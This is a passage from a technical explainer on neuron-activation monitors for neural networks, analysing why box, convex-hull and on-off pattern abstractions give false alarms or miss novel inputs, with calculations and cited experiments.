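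Putting d = 8 into the formula could give a badly wrong false-alarm rate. The rate falls when neurons share their extreme inputs, but neurons can be fully redundant without sharing them. Suppose that the inputs differ only in the angle of a line, and that each of 40 neurons responds most strongly to a different angle. The angle determines all 40 activations, so the intrinsic dimension of the data is 1. Yet each neuron's largest activation comes from the training image closest to the angle that most strongly activates it. If the training set is large enough for these images to be distinct, there are at least 40 extreme vectors, and the false-alarm rate is at least about 40/(n + 1), half the limit for 40 arbitrary neurons.

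Dependence can also raise the rate above the independent value, if exceedances on different neurons tend to occur on different inputs. The limit of 2d/(n + 1) still holds, so the increase is very small when the rate is low. In the first row of the table, the independent rate and the limit both round to 1.3%.

### Overfitting and changed conditions

Exchangeability is the weaker premise. Monitors usually record activations from the same images used to train the network, and the network's weights depend on those images but not on new ones. Swapping a training image for a new one would change the weights, so the two are not exchangeable, even if both came from the same camera on the same day.

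The effect is presumably small when the network does about as well on new images as on its training images. In Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, the digit networks classified about 99% of both training and test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 networks also reached 99% on training images, but only 71% to 95% on test images, depending on how many classes they had learned. A network that overfits like this may produce more concentrated activations on its training images than on new ones, which would make the recorded intervals too narrow.

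A small increase in the spread of activations can raise the false-alarm rate considerably, because the limits of a tight box lie far out in the tails of the distribution. Suppose that activations follow a bell curve and that their standard deviation is 10% larger for new images than for training images. With 6,000 training vectors and 40 independent neurons, the false-alarm rate then rises from 1.3% to about 4%.

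The remedy is to record the activations of held-out images, which, like future images, the network was not trained on. Henzinger and colleagues note that their construction does not require the network's own training data. However, held-out images are usually scarcer than training images, so n is smaller.

Held-out images do not help if conditions change after the monitor is built, for example because a camera ages or the weather changes. Nothing then limits the false-alarm rate, and more data from the old conditions may not lower it much. A wide layer is also more sensitive to such changes. If a change in lighting raises each neuron's chance of leaving its interval to 1%, a box on 40 independent neurons flags 33% of ordinary inputs, and one on 512 flags 99.4%. These count as false alarms only if the network still classifies the inputs correctly.

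### Why a convex hull needs far more data

Needing data in proportion to d is inconvenient but mild by the standards of the curse of dimensionality. The requirement can be much worse for a monitor that uses the convex hull of the recorded vectors instead of a box. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them, like a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. Because a box is also convex, the hull of the recorded vectors always lies inside their box. A hull monitor would therefore be finer and raise at least as many false alarms.

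By the rank argument, tighter shapes raise extra alarms because they compare a new vector with the record along more directions. A box uses d directions, one per neuron. A convex hull uses every direction, meaning every weighted sum of the activations, and a vector lies outside it if it exceeds all recorded vectors in at least one. An octagon is in between, with limits on each neuron and on the sum and difference of each pair, or 2d² limits in total. Each limit adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the false-alarm rate. With n = 6,000 recorded vectors and d = 40 neurons, the rate is at most 53% for the octagon and 1.3% for the box.

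The same formula applies to the hull, whose extreme vectors are its corners, or vertices. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024) use it in *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples*, where the chance that a new point falls outside the hull of N points is the expected number of vertices among N + 1 points, divided by N + 1. A box has at most 2d extreme vectors, however large the record grows. But in high dimensions, nearly all points of a realistic sample can be vertices of the hull, in which case nearly all new points fall outside it.

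The number of points needed for the hull to contain most new points depends on the distribution. In *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020) collect results for points drawn uniformly from a solid body, where the chance that a new point lands in the hull equals the share of the volume that the hull fills. For a cube, the hull goes from filling almost nothing to filling almost everything at around 2.14^d points. For a ball, the threshold is around d^(d/2), which grows faster than any exponential. They also prove that for a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, an exponential number of points is both necessary and sufficient.

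The cube allows a direct comparison with the box, because the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a cube are independent. With 40 neurons, about 8,000 vectors keep the box's false-alarm rate at 1%. The hull needs around 2.14^40 vectors, or 16 trillion, before it covers most of the cube. This figure is rough, because the threshold is exact only as d grows without limit, but no plausible correction would reduce it to a number of vectors that could be collected in practice.

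*A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) shows that, beyond the cube and the ball, the hull needs at least exponentially many points to fill a significant share of the volume for all log-concave distributions on convex bodies, a broad family of single-peaked distributions that includes the even spread. Zhao and colleagues consider distributions that look the same in every direction and derive sample sizes that are sufficient for the hull to capture almost every new point. These sizes are at least exponential in d in all three families they study, and are largest for distributions with a sharp outer edge. Zhao and colleagues conclude that exponentially many samples are necessary, but a sufficient condition cannot establish that. For the ball, their condition grows like e^(c d² log d) for some constant c > 0, whereas d^(d/2) equals e^(½ d log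 d), so their condition requires far more points than the hull needs.

The best-known statement of the argument, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), misstates a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, which it attributes to Bárány and Füredi. The paper says that a new point almost surely lies in the sample's convex hull if the sample has more than 2^(d/2)/d points, and almost surely lies outside if it has fewer. The claim about smaller samples is correct, but the original theorem concerns the sample size at which some point first lies inside the hull of the others. At that size almost every point is still a vertex, so a new point almost surely lands outside. The hull needs about d^(d/2) points to fill the ball. In 40 dimensions, the paper's threshold is 26,000 points, while the correct one is of the order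 of 10^32. Correcting the error strengthens the paper's argument that new points hardly ever fall inside the hull.

### Hulls of real images and learned features

Real images are not evenly spread in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how often test images lie in the hull of the training images. They first varied the number of pixels, either by taking small patches from the centre of each image or by shrinking the whole image. For digits, CIFAR and ImageNet, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and was negligible long before the images reached full size.

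Then they did the same with learned features, the case that matters for monitors. They passed the images through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random, and checked the test images against the hull. For comparison, the last column of the table adds the share that the rank argument guarantees on average for a tight box around 50,000 exchangeable vectors.

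| Features used | Digits inside hull | CIFAR inside hull | ImageNet inside hull | Inside a box (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% | at least 99.96% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% | at least 99.92% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% | at least 99.88% |

The hulls for digits and CIFAR were built from 50,000 images, and the one for ImageNet from about a million. The network had not been trained on the digits or the CIFAR images, so overfitting to them cannot explain the result. With only 30 features, a hull monitor would flag every ordinary CIFAR image, while a box should flag at most about one in 800.

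Training the network did not reliably help. With 30 features from an untrained ResNet-18, the hull contained 0% of the digits, 0% of the CIFAR images and 3% of the ImageNet images. With 30 random weighted sums of the pixels, it contained 15% of the CIFAR images and 22% of the ImageNet images, more than with the trained features.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, reports the same for whole layers. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, every test image lay outside the hull, both in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and in the 64-dimensional layer after it. Every test image was also outside the hull in pixel space, but not very far. The most distant one was about 3,500 units away, while two training images were 4,838 units apart on average and the hull's greatest width was 13,621. This suggests that a hull with a generous margin might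 accept many ordinary images that the tight hull rejects.

### Does it matter whether an input is in the hull?

Balestriero and colleagues were writing about generalization, not monitors. They wanted to refute the idea that neural networks work well because they interpolate, meaning that the new inputs they handle lie in the hull of the training data. If almost no test input lies in the hull and networks still classify test inputs well, hull membership cannot explain their success.

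Bonnasse-Gahot replied that they had looked in the wrong space. The activations may lie on a curved surface of few dimensions, where a point between two others can be outside their convex hull in the full space. After the autoencoder compressed the 128 activations to 8 numbers or fewer, nearly all test images lay in the convex hull of the training images.

Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that test images fall outside the hull in the original space. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular dimension-reduction methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube in the plane. Each corner lies outside the hull of all the others, but in the plots many appeared to lie among the rest. So a point's membership in the hull in a compressed space implies nothing about its membership in the original space. Balestriero and colleagues also built artificial data that follow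 a one-dimensional curve through many dimensions. The sample size needed for the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding more dimensions around it made no difference. A hull monitor therefore benefits from redundancy among neurons only if that redundancy is linear rather than curved.

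The more useful part of Bonnasse-Gahot's paper for a monitor tests whether membership in the hull predicts the network's mistakes. With 16 compressed numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so images inside and outside could be compared. Distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes better than membership did. Images far from all training data were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and images just outside it but close to training data were usually classified correctly. Once distance was taken into account, membership had no reliable effect across the networks and datasets.

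An earlier survey of ordinary classification problems found more evidence in favour of the hull. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) analysed 109 public datasets with 2 to 3,758 features. They found that whether test points fell inside the hull helped to explain how well models generalised, whereas the number of dimensions was only weakly related to it. They note that the hull becomes useless when dimensions outnumber data points, because the points then lie in a flat subspace that a new point will almost never hit. The two findings are compatible, since hull membership can be informative only where a fair share of test points falls on each side, and in a layer with hundreds of neurons practically all of them fall outside.

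When a network correctly classifies ordinary inputs that fall outside the hull, a hull monitor's warnings on those inputs are false alarms. The box avoids this problem because it leaves out most of the hull's constraints.

### What happens when the test images join the record

If false alarms come from too little data, more data should remove them, but it also widens the boxes and could let more novel inputs through. Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by including the test images in the data used to build the boxes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, but the detection of novel inputs often barely changed.

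The rank argument gives a rough estimate of how many false alarms would remain on fresh images. For digits, adding the test set raises the number of vectors per class from about 6,000 to 7,000. With one box on 40 independent neurons, this would lower the expected false-alarm rate only from 1.3% to 1.1%, removing about one false alarm in seven.

Ranks can also be used to estimate how many of the box's 80 limits would change with the extra data. If training and test vectors are exchangeable, each limit has a one in seven chance of moving when the 1,000 test vectors are added, because that is the chance that the most extreme of the 7,000 vectors is a test vector. About 11 limits would move, though ranks do not determine how far. Detection therefore presumably held up even though the boxes grew.

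Adding test images also helps when the network has overfitted. The enlarged box contains the box around the test vectors alone, and those vectors are exchangeable with future ones even if the training vectors are not. The enlarged box's average false-alarm rate on new images is therefore at most 2d/(m + 1), where d is the number of neurons and m is the number of test images recorded for the class. With 1,000 test images and 40 neurons, this bound is 8.0%. With 512 neurons it exceeds 100%, so 1,000 test images per class are too few for the bound to be informative.

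## Why boxes accept inputs unlike any training example

Because a box constrains each neuron separately, it raises far fewer false alarms than a convex hull, but it also accepts every combination of individually ordinary values, including combinations unlike any that a training input produced.

### Lost correlations

Suppose two neurons respond to related features. On the training inputs of one class, each ranges from 0 to 1, but they never differ by more than 0.1. The recorded vectors lie in a narrow band along the diagonal of a square, but the box covers the whole square. A novel input with the vector (0.9, 0.1) is far from the band, but the monitor accepts it because each value is within its neuron's recorded range. A 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues illustrates this with an ellipse of correlated activations, where a point can be within the ellipse's range on both axes and still lie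 well outside it.

The band fills 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the square, so 81% of the box is empty. If a layer of 40 neurons consists of 20 independent pairs like this one, the shares multiply, so the data occupy 0.19²⁰ of the layer's box, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁵.

A box also accepts vectors unlike any training example when two neurons exclude each other. If one neuron is always off when the other is on, the recorded vectors lie along two edges of the box, but the box still accepts vectors in which both neurons are strongly active.

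### How much of a box is empty

A box can be almost entirely empty even if no two neurons are correlated. Suppose that the feature vectors of a class fill a ball, so that only a few activations can be far from their averages at once. The ball fills this share of the smallest cube around it:

π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

| Neurons (d) | Share of the cube that the ball fills |
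|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 2.5 in 100 million |
| 40 | 3 in 10²¹ |

A monitor's box would be smaller than this cube, because it encloses a finite sample and hardly any vector in a high-dimensional ball comes near the maximum on a given axis. For 6,000 vectors drawn uniformly from a ball in 40 dimensions, the box typically extends just over half the ball's radius from the center along each axis. This box still has several billion times the volume of the ball.

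The corners of a box are the points farthest from its centre. In a 40-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each corner is 3.16 from the centre of the cube, while the centre of each face is 0.5 away. A box over d neurons has 2^d corners, one for each way of choosing the upper or lower limit on every neuron. With 40 neurons, that makes 1.1 trillion corners. A class of handwritten digits has about 6,000 training images, so even if each image produced a vector in a different corner, only about one corner in 180 million would contain a training vector.

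Widening every side of a box by 10% multiplies its volume by 1.1^d, where d is the number of neurons. That factor is 45 for 40 neurons and about 10²¹ for 512. Henzinger and colleagues widened their boxes by 10% for traffic signs, which multiplied the volume by 3,000 in their layer of 84 neurons.

In a ReLU layer, these factors overstate the growth because activations cannot be negative. If a neuron's lower limit is zero, half of the added width lies below zero and is unreachable. If every lower limit is zero, the reachable volume grows by a factor of 1.05^d, which is about 7 for 40 neurons and 7 × 10¹⁰ for 512.

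### Why the empty volume is not a miss rate

Novel inputs cannot be spread evenly over the space in and around the box. If they were, volumes like these would determine the miss rate, and enlarging each side of the box by 10% in a layer of 512 neurons would multiply that rate by 10²¹. Since a miss rate cannot exceed 1, the original rate would have to be below 10⁻²¹. A monitor with that rate would never miss a novel input in practice, but real monitors do.

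The feature vectors of novel inputs may instead gather in a small region. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that, for a given trained network, these vectors lie close to a single point. In one of its examples, the network was trained on faces and the novel inputs are ImageNet photographs. If novel vectors cluster this way, the miss rate depends almost entirely on whether the box contains that point.

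Adding neurons may greatly increase the empty share of the box, but it cannot make the monitor miss an input that it caught before, as long as the existing intervals stay the same. Each extra neuron only adds a condition that an input must meet to be accepted. If a novel input had an independent 5% chance of leaving the interval on each of d neurons, the miss rate would be 0.95^d, which is 13% for 40 neurons and practically zero for 512. Real neurons overlap in what they detect, so the rate would fall more slowly, but it could not rise.

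Dimension alone therefore does not make a box monitor vacuous. Something must also widen the intervals or put the novel inputs inside them.

Empty volume matters directly in formal verification. Cheng and colleagues describe in the tutorial how engineers can prove that no vector inside the box leads to an unsafe output, and rely on the monitor to flag vectors outside it. This is much easier than proving the same for all possible images. But the proof has to cover the whole box, so it fails if the network gives an unsafe output anywhere inside, even at a corner that no image can reach.

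### Intervals that are too wide

A single training vector can set an interval's limit, so one outlier can stretch the interval far beyond the other recorded values. This happens more often when the distribution of activations has heavy tails. If activations follow a normal distribution, one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 10,000 lies more than 3.7 above it. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, these thresholds are 5.9 and 12.8 standard deviations. Adding training data reduces false alarms, but with heavy tails it also makes the box much wider.

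Some networks produce heavy tails. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied the last feature layer of networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. In one network, SwinV2-B, the norms, or lengths, of the 1,024-component feature vectors varied much more than a bell-curve model fitted to the same data would predict, both within classes and between them. A vector with an unusually large norm can stretch many intervals at once. However, a network of another type, trained with carefully tuned augmentation and regularisation, had norms close to the prediction.

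Engineers may also widen the intervals on purpose, because a tight box produces more false alarms as neurons are added. The existing intervals then change with the number of neurons, so the argument that extra neurons cannot cause misses does not apply.

Suppose, as a simple model, that activations are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the engineer chooses intervals of equal width that give a 1% false alarm rate for the whole monitor. The table gives the calculated miss rates for novel inputs that shift a single neuron by three standard deviations and for those that shift every neuron by one standard deviation.

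| Neurons | Distance from mean to limit, in standard deviations | Misses if one neuron shifts by 3 | Misses if every neuron shifts by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 34% | 94% |
| 40 | 3.66 | 74% | 86% |
| 512 | 4.27 | 89% | 76% |

At a fixed false-alarm rate, extra neurons improve detection if the novelty affects all of them and worsen it if the novelty affects only one. It worsens because the intervals have to widen to accommodate neurons that carry no information about the novel input. In this model the intervals widen slowly, by 17% between 40 and 512 neurons. If activations followed the heavy-tailed t-distribution above, the same increase in neurons would more than double the width.

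### Novel inputs with small activations

A monitor can also miss novel inputs because their activations are too small to fall outside any interval. If all the lower limits in a ReLU layer are zero, the box contains the zero vector, and an accepted vector stays in the box when scaled down. Scaling down can also bring a rejected vector into the box. For example, if a novel vector exceeds the upper limits by at most 50%, reducing all its activations by a third brings it inside.

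A box can reject such a faint input only through a neuron that was on for every recorded input of the class. Large records weaken this protection. If a neuron is off for one in 1,000 ordinary inputs of a class, a record of 6,000 vectors has a 99.8% chance of including a zero for that neuron. Enlarging the box also weakens the protection, because widening an interval such as [0.02, 1] by 10% moves its lower limit below zero.

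Some evidence suggests that novel inputs produce weak activations. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on digits and on CIFAR-10, then tested them on images with increasing rotation or noise. The signal in the later layers consistently weakened as the images became less like the training data.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly to a limited set of directions, largely those that training inputs use. More of a novel input's vector lies outside these directions, so the layer passes on less of it, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer. As evidence, they found that the share of the vector lying along the layer's strongest directions fell as the distortion increased.

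When little signal reaches the later layers, their constants largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that this output is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that means probabilities close to the class frequencies in the training data, so a threshold on the output probability might catch some of the faint inputs that a box misses. Henzinger and colleagues combined their box monitor with such a threshold and found no combination clearly better. However, their novel inputs were ordinary images of held-back classes, which need not produce weak activations.

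Some novel inputs produce strong activations. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead the network, and these adversarial images produced stronger activations than the originals in every layer. In a network that estimates age from faces, blurring the image weakened the activations, but adding impulse noise (isolated corrupted pixels) strengthened them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unseen images often have smaller feature norms, but that unrecognisable or adversarial images can still activate the network.

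Müller and Hein, however, found that natural photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, taken from the NINCO collection, often had larger norms than ImageNet images. Noise and other synthetic images tended to have smaller norms. Both findings held for networks with and without pretraining on additional data. Müller and Hein suggest that earlier reports of small norms for novel inputs came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

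Weak activations could therefore plausibly explain why a monitor misses an image with little structure, such as one taken with the lens covered, but not why it would miss a sharp photograph of an unknown object.

Müller and Hein also tested the effect of small norms directly, using a different detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far a vector is from the nearest class mean and gives more weight to directions in which the training vectors vary little. The researchers multiplied the SwinV2-B vectors of the NINCO photographs by a constant and left the vectors of known images unchanged. At twice the original norm, the detector rejected every novel photograph. At about half the original norm, it accepted all of them, and it also accepted the zero vector.

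They then used 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as noise and single colours, and counted the detector as failing on a kind if it missed at least 10% of those images. It failed on 5, 10 or 14 of the 17, depending on the network. Dividing every vector by its norm before computing the distance removed all of these failures. It also lowered the average miss rate on five sets of natural images from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 networks, at a 5% false alarm rate.

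Dividing activation vectors by their norms might also help a box monitor, because it would move vectors with small norms away from zero. But it would discard the norm, which a box can use to detect unusually strong activations, and Müller and Hein's results do not show which effect would be larger.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) offers another explanation for why detectors miss simple images. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class contract towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. The paper argues that this contraction makes classification easier but leaves the network insensitive to simple geometric structures. A box might be less affected than other detectors, because the contraction also narrows its intervals.

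### Searching for empty corners

*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the corners of a box that are far from all training data, and examines what the network predicts there. Listing a trillion corners is impractical, so the method represents regions of the box as bit strings and stores sets of these strings in a binary decision diagram.

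The encoding divides each neuron's interval into a thin strip at each end and equal parts in between. With three bits per neuron, the lower strip is 000, the two middle parts are 001 and 011, and the upper strip is 111. Moving to the next part changes one bit, so the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of steps between their regions. A corner is a string in which every neuron's bits are either 000 or 111.

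The algorithm first encodes all training vectors and removes their strings from the set of all corners, leaving the unsupported corners, which contain no training vector. It then removes every corner within a chosen Hamming distance of a training string. In a two-neuron example, the corners 000111 and 111000 are unsupported. One training vector has the string 011000, which differs from 111000 in one bit, so a filter with distance 1 leaves only 000111. If the monitor has several boxes, the algorithm also discards any corner that lies well inside another box.

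The experiments used layers of 40 neurons for digits and 84 for traffic signs. For each network, Cheng and colleagues drew ten vectors from each of 1,000 unsupported corners and fed them directly into the rest of the network, without looking for images that produce them. The digit network assigned a high probability to one class at many corners more than three bits from any training string. The monitor would accept these vectors if the predicted class matched the box, and the output probability would not indicate a problem either.

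They then used the corners to fine-tune the network. They froze all layers up to the monitored one, so that the feature vectors stayed the same and the monitor remained valid. They trained the later layers on the original training vectors with their correct labels, and on the corner vectors labelled as equally likely to belong to each of the ten classes. After fine-tuning, the network gave each class a probability of about 1/10 on the corner vectors. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and from 98.80% to 98.84% on the test images.

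Fine-tuning therefore reduced confidence at the selected corners with almost no downside. These 1,000 corners are about one in a billion of the corners of a 40-neuron box, so the result says little about the rest. It also doesn't show whether real inputs ever reach such corners. Even if novel vectors were spread evenly over the box, the chance that all 40 activations would lie in the outer 10% at either end of their ranges would be 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. The corner where every neuron is at its lower limit deserves more attention than this figure suggests, because inputs with very small activations land there if all lower limits are zero.

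Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of producing images whose feature vectors fall in the box's empty corners. They first tried to find the parts of an image responsible for each neuron's highest and lowest activations and combine them into a new image. But the parts overlapped too much. In a speed-limit sign, for example, largely the same area accounted for both extremes. Their second method adjusted the pixels of a training image step by step until its feature vector reached a chosen corner and the network confidently gave a wrong answer. This worked in some cases, including a 1 that the network then read as a 4, but it was difficult when the strips were thin. The results show that empty corners are a weakness against deliberately altered images, but there is no comparable evidence that natural novel images land in them.

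### Can a tighter shape solve the problem?

If boxes accept too many inputs because they don't capture relationships between neurons, an abstraction that captures those relationships should do better. Henzinger and colleagues' comparison of balls, octagons and boxes on handwritten digits tests this idea.

Balls were too coarse to be effective, even though a ball fills almost none of the cube around it. A monitor's ball has to reach the most distant training vector and has the same radius on every axis. Suppose that one neuron ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 0.01. The ball's radius must be at least 0.5, so it allows the second neuron to reach values around 50 times its recorded maximum, which a box would flag.

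Octagons would reject the vector (0.9, 0.1) in the correlated example, because they also limit the difference between the two neurons. But in the experiment, boxes at four layers made fewer errors of both kinds than the more precise octagons did at one layer, and ran about 60 times as fast.

On this dataset, simple limits on additional layers were a better use of computation than pairwise limits within one layer. The comparison does not show that correlations are useless, because the four-layer monitor also covered more neurons.

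Octagons capture only some correlations, too. Suppose that the first neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and the second's is always three times as large. The vector (0.5, 2.4) breaks this pattern, but the octagon accepts it because its difference of 1.9 and sum of 2.9 fall within the recorded ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 4. Dividing the second neuron's activations by three would make the octagon reject the same input. An octagon monitor's warnings can therefore depend on how the neurons' activations are scaled, unlike a box monitor's.

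An ellipsoid based on the Mahalanobis distance adapts to any linear correlation and to the scale of each neuron. But it needs a variance for each neuron and a covariance for each pair, or 820 numbers for 40 neurons and 131,328 for 512. A class with fewer training vectors than neurons has too few for a usable estimate of its own. The detector that Müller and Hein studied avoids this by using one set of covariances for all classes, but they found that the classes often differ too much for the shared set to fit well. With its threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs, such a detector can also flag recorded vectors, which a box never does.

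Henzinger and colleagues found their experiments with more precise shapes unconvincing and relied on clustering instead. The resulting smaller boxes can together follow a diagonal band or leave a gap between two groups of vectors, and the monitor still checks each box one neuron at a time.

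## Sets of on-off patterns: from too few repeats to too many matches

A set of on-off patterns records which neurons were active together, so it can reject combinations that a box accepts. If two neurons were never on at the same time in training, the record may contain 10 and 01 but not 11, and the monitor warns when both are on. But it also warns about every ordinary combination missing from its record. With d neurons there are 2^d possible patterns, and n training inputs supply at most n of them. There are about 2.1 million possible patterns for 21 neurons and 1.1 trillion for 40, far more than the training images of any class can cover.

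These counts alone do not determine the false-alarm rate, because ordinary inputs produce some patterns much more often than others.

### How often two inputs share a pattern

Suppose each neuron is on for 90% of ordinary inputs, independently of the others. Two inputs agree on a given neuron with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they share the whole pattern of d neurons with probability 0.82^d. This is 1.5% for 21 neurons and 0.04% for 40.

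With 40 neurons and 6,000 recorded inputs, a new input would match 2.1 of them on average. This average is misleading because about 60% of the matches come from a single pattern, the one with every neuron on. Only 1.5% of inputs produce it, and the record contains about 89 copies. Most other inputs have no match, so in this model a monitor without enlargement flags about 80% of ordinary inputs. With 21 neurons and 780 recorded inputs, it flags 43%.

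Neurons in a real layer are not independent, so these figures are only a reference point. Counting repeats in the record gives a better estimate.

### Estimating the false-alarm rate from patterns seen once

The rank argument for boxes has a counterpart for patterns. Put the new input in with the n recorded ones. Its pattern is missing from the record exactly when that pattern occurs only once among all n + 1. If the inputs are exchangeable, any of them could equally well have been the new one, so

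false-alarm rate = (expected number of patterns that occur once among n + 1 inputs) / (n + 1).

An engineer computes the Good–Turing estimate by counting the patterns that occur exactly once among the n recorded inputs and dividing by n. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it in terms of species, as an estimate of the probability that the next specimen belongs to a species not yet seen.

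Suppose ten training images of a class give five patterns, of which one occurs five times, another occurs twice, and three occur once each. The estimate is 3/10, so about 30% of new images of this class should trigger a warning.

On average the estimate is too high by less than 1/n, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014). For a single record the typical error is larger, of order 1/√n, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) shows. The true false-alarm rate also varies from one training set to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the probability that the rate exceeds its average by ε or more. With 6,000 inputs, at most one training set in 20 therefore has a rate more than 2.2 percentage points above average. With 780 inputs, the margin is 6.2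 points.

The estimate is least reliable when the rate is very low. In the earlier toy network, pattern 11 occurs twice and 01 three times, so the estimate is zero, but five inputs are too few to rule out false alarms. Without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can guarantee a small relative error.

The same counts can suggest whether more data would help. If Φ_k patterns occur exactly k times, and the engineer collects t·n further inputs, the Good–Toulmin estimate of the number of new patterns is

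tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For the ten images above, the formula predicts 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 new patterns in ten more images. For 20 more images, it predicts 6 − 4 + 32 = 34, which is impossible. It works well up to a doubling of the data but can become unstable beyond that.

Both estimates need inputs that are independent or at least exchangeable, and the traffic-sign images are not. According to the dataset's official page, *gtsrb dataset*, the training images are grouped into tracks, each with 30 photographs of one physical sign. The roughly 780 training images of the stop sign therefore show only about 26 physical signs. Photographs of the same sign probably repeat each other's patterns, which leaves few patterns that occur only once and makes the Good–Turing estimate too low for a sign the network has never seen. Counting the images whose pattern occurs in no other track would give a fairer estimate.

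He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often patterns repeat. If n images produce m distinct patterns, their redundancy ratio is r = (n − m)/n. A low ratio implies many false alarms. Each repeated pattern accounts for at least two images, so at least n(1 − 2r) images have a unique pattern, and the Good–Turing estimate is at least 1 − 2r. With r = 1%, a monitor without enlargement would flag at least 98% of ordinary inputs.

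In digit networks with one hidden layer, the ratio fell from nearly 1 to almost 0 as the layer became wider, for both training and test images. A monitor on such a wide layer would flag almost everything. Repeats were more common nearer the output. In a network with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, almost every image had its own pattern in the first layer, and the ratio rose gradually in later layers. This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of only 6.9% on a layer of 40 neurons just before the output, where the independent model gives 80%.

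### What Hamming enlargement adds

To enlarge the recorded set by one step, Cheng and colleagues' algorithm takes each neuron in turn and lets its bit have either value. Starting from 001, this adds 101, 011 and 000. Repeating the step adds the patterns at distance 2, and so on. At distance γ, one recorded pattern grows to

1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 + … + C(d, γ)

patterns, where C(d, γ) is the number of ways to choose γ of the d bits. The table gives this number and the largest share of all patterns that a full record could cover. It assumes 780 stop-sign images for 21 neurons and 6,000 digit images for 40.

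| Distance | Patterns per recorded pattern, 21 neurons | Largest share covered | Patterns per recorded pattern, 40 neurons | Largest share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04% | 1 | 0.0000005% |
| 1 | 22 | 0.8% | 41 | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 232 | 8.6% | 821 | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 1,562 | 58% | 10,701 | 0.006% |

The actual shares are smaller, because some images produce the same pattern and the enlarged sets of similar patterns overlap. But the same distance is a much larger change for 21 neurons than for 40.

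A monitor that allows a large distance relative to the number of bits can accept so many patterns that it rules out very little. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes an early design for a hardware monitor that compressed measurements of a network's behaviour into a 24-bit fingerprint and accepted fingerprints close to any of five reference points. Keeping false alarms on ordinary inputs low required a distance of 10, at which a single reference point covers 27.1% of all fingerprints, so Sateesan and Dushku abandoned the design.

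A ReLU network computes a fixed linear function of its input as long as its on-off pattern stays the same. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that switching one neuron changes the matrix of this function by a matrix of rank one, the simplest possible change. Two inputs whose patterns are a small Hamming distance apart therefore go through similar computations. But a low-rank change can still have a large effect, and Hamming distance counts switching a neuron off as one step whether the neuron was barely on or strongly on.

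Enlargement also treats all neurons alike, although some are much more informative than others. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large share of a trained network's neurons were always on or always off for the training data. Such a neuron causes no false alarms on that data, and a change in its state would be a strong sign of novelty. At distance 1, the monitor ignores that change if the rest of the pattern matches a recorded one.

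*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* enlarges the set more selectively, using its conservative bounds on each training input's activations. A bit may take both values only if the range between these bounds crosses the neuron's threshold. For example, if the ranges are 0 to 0.07 for one neuron and 0.28 to 0.38 for another, the monitor stores 01 and 11. Enlarging 11 by one Hamming step would also add 10, even though the second neuron is on throughout its range.

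The paper tested monitors with this kind of protection on a small race track, where a network computed a vehicle's route from camera images. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, ice and a construction site stayed roughly the same. Some other monitors in the test raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind. The reported rates do not separate on-off monitors from those that record ranges, so they support protecting the record against disturbances but are not specific evidence for this way of choosing bits.

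### Why the share of patterns covered is not a miss rate

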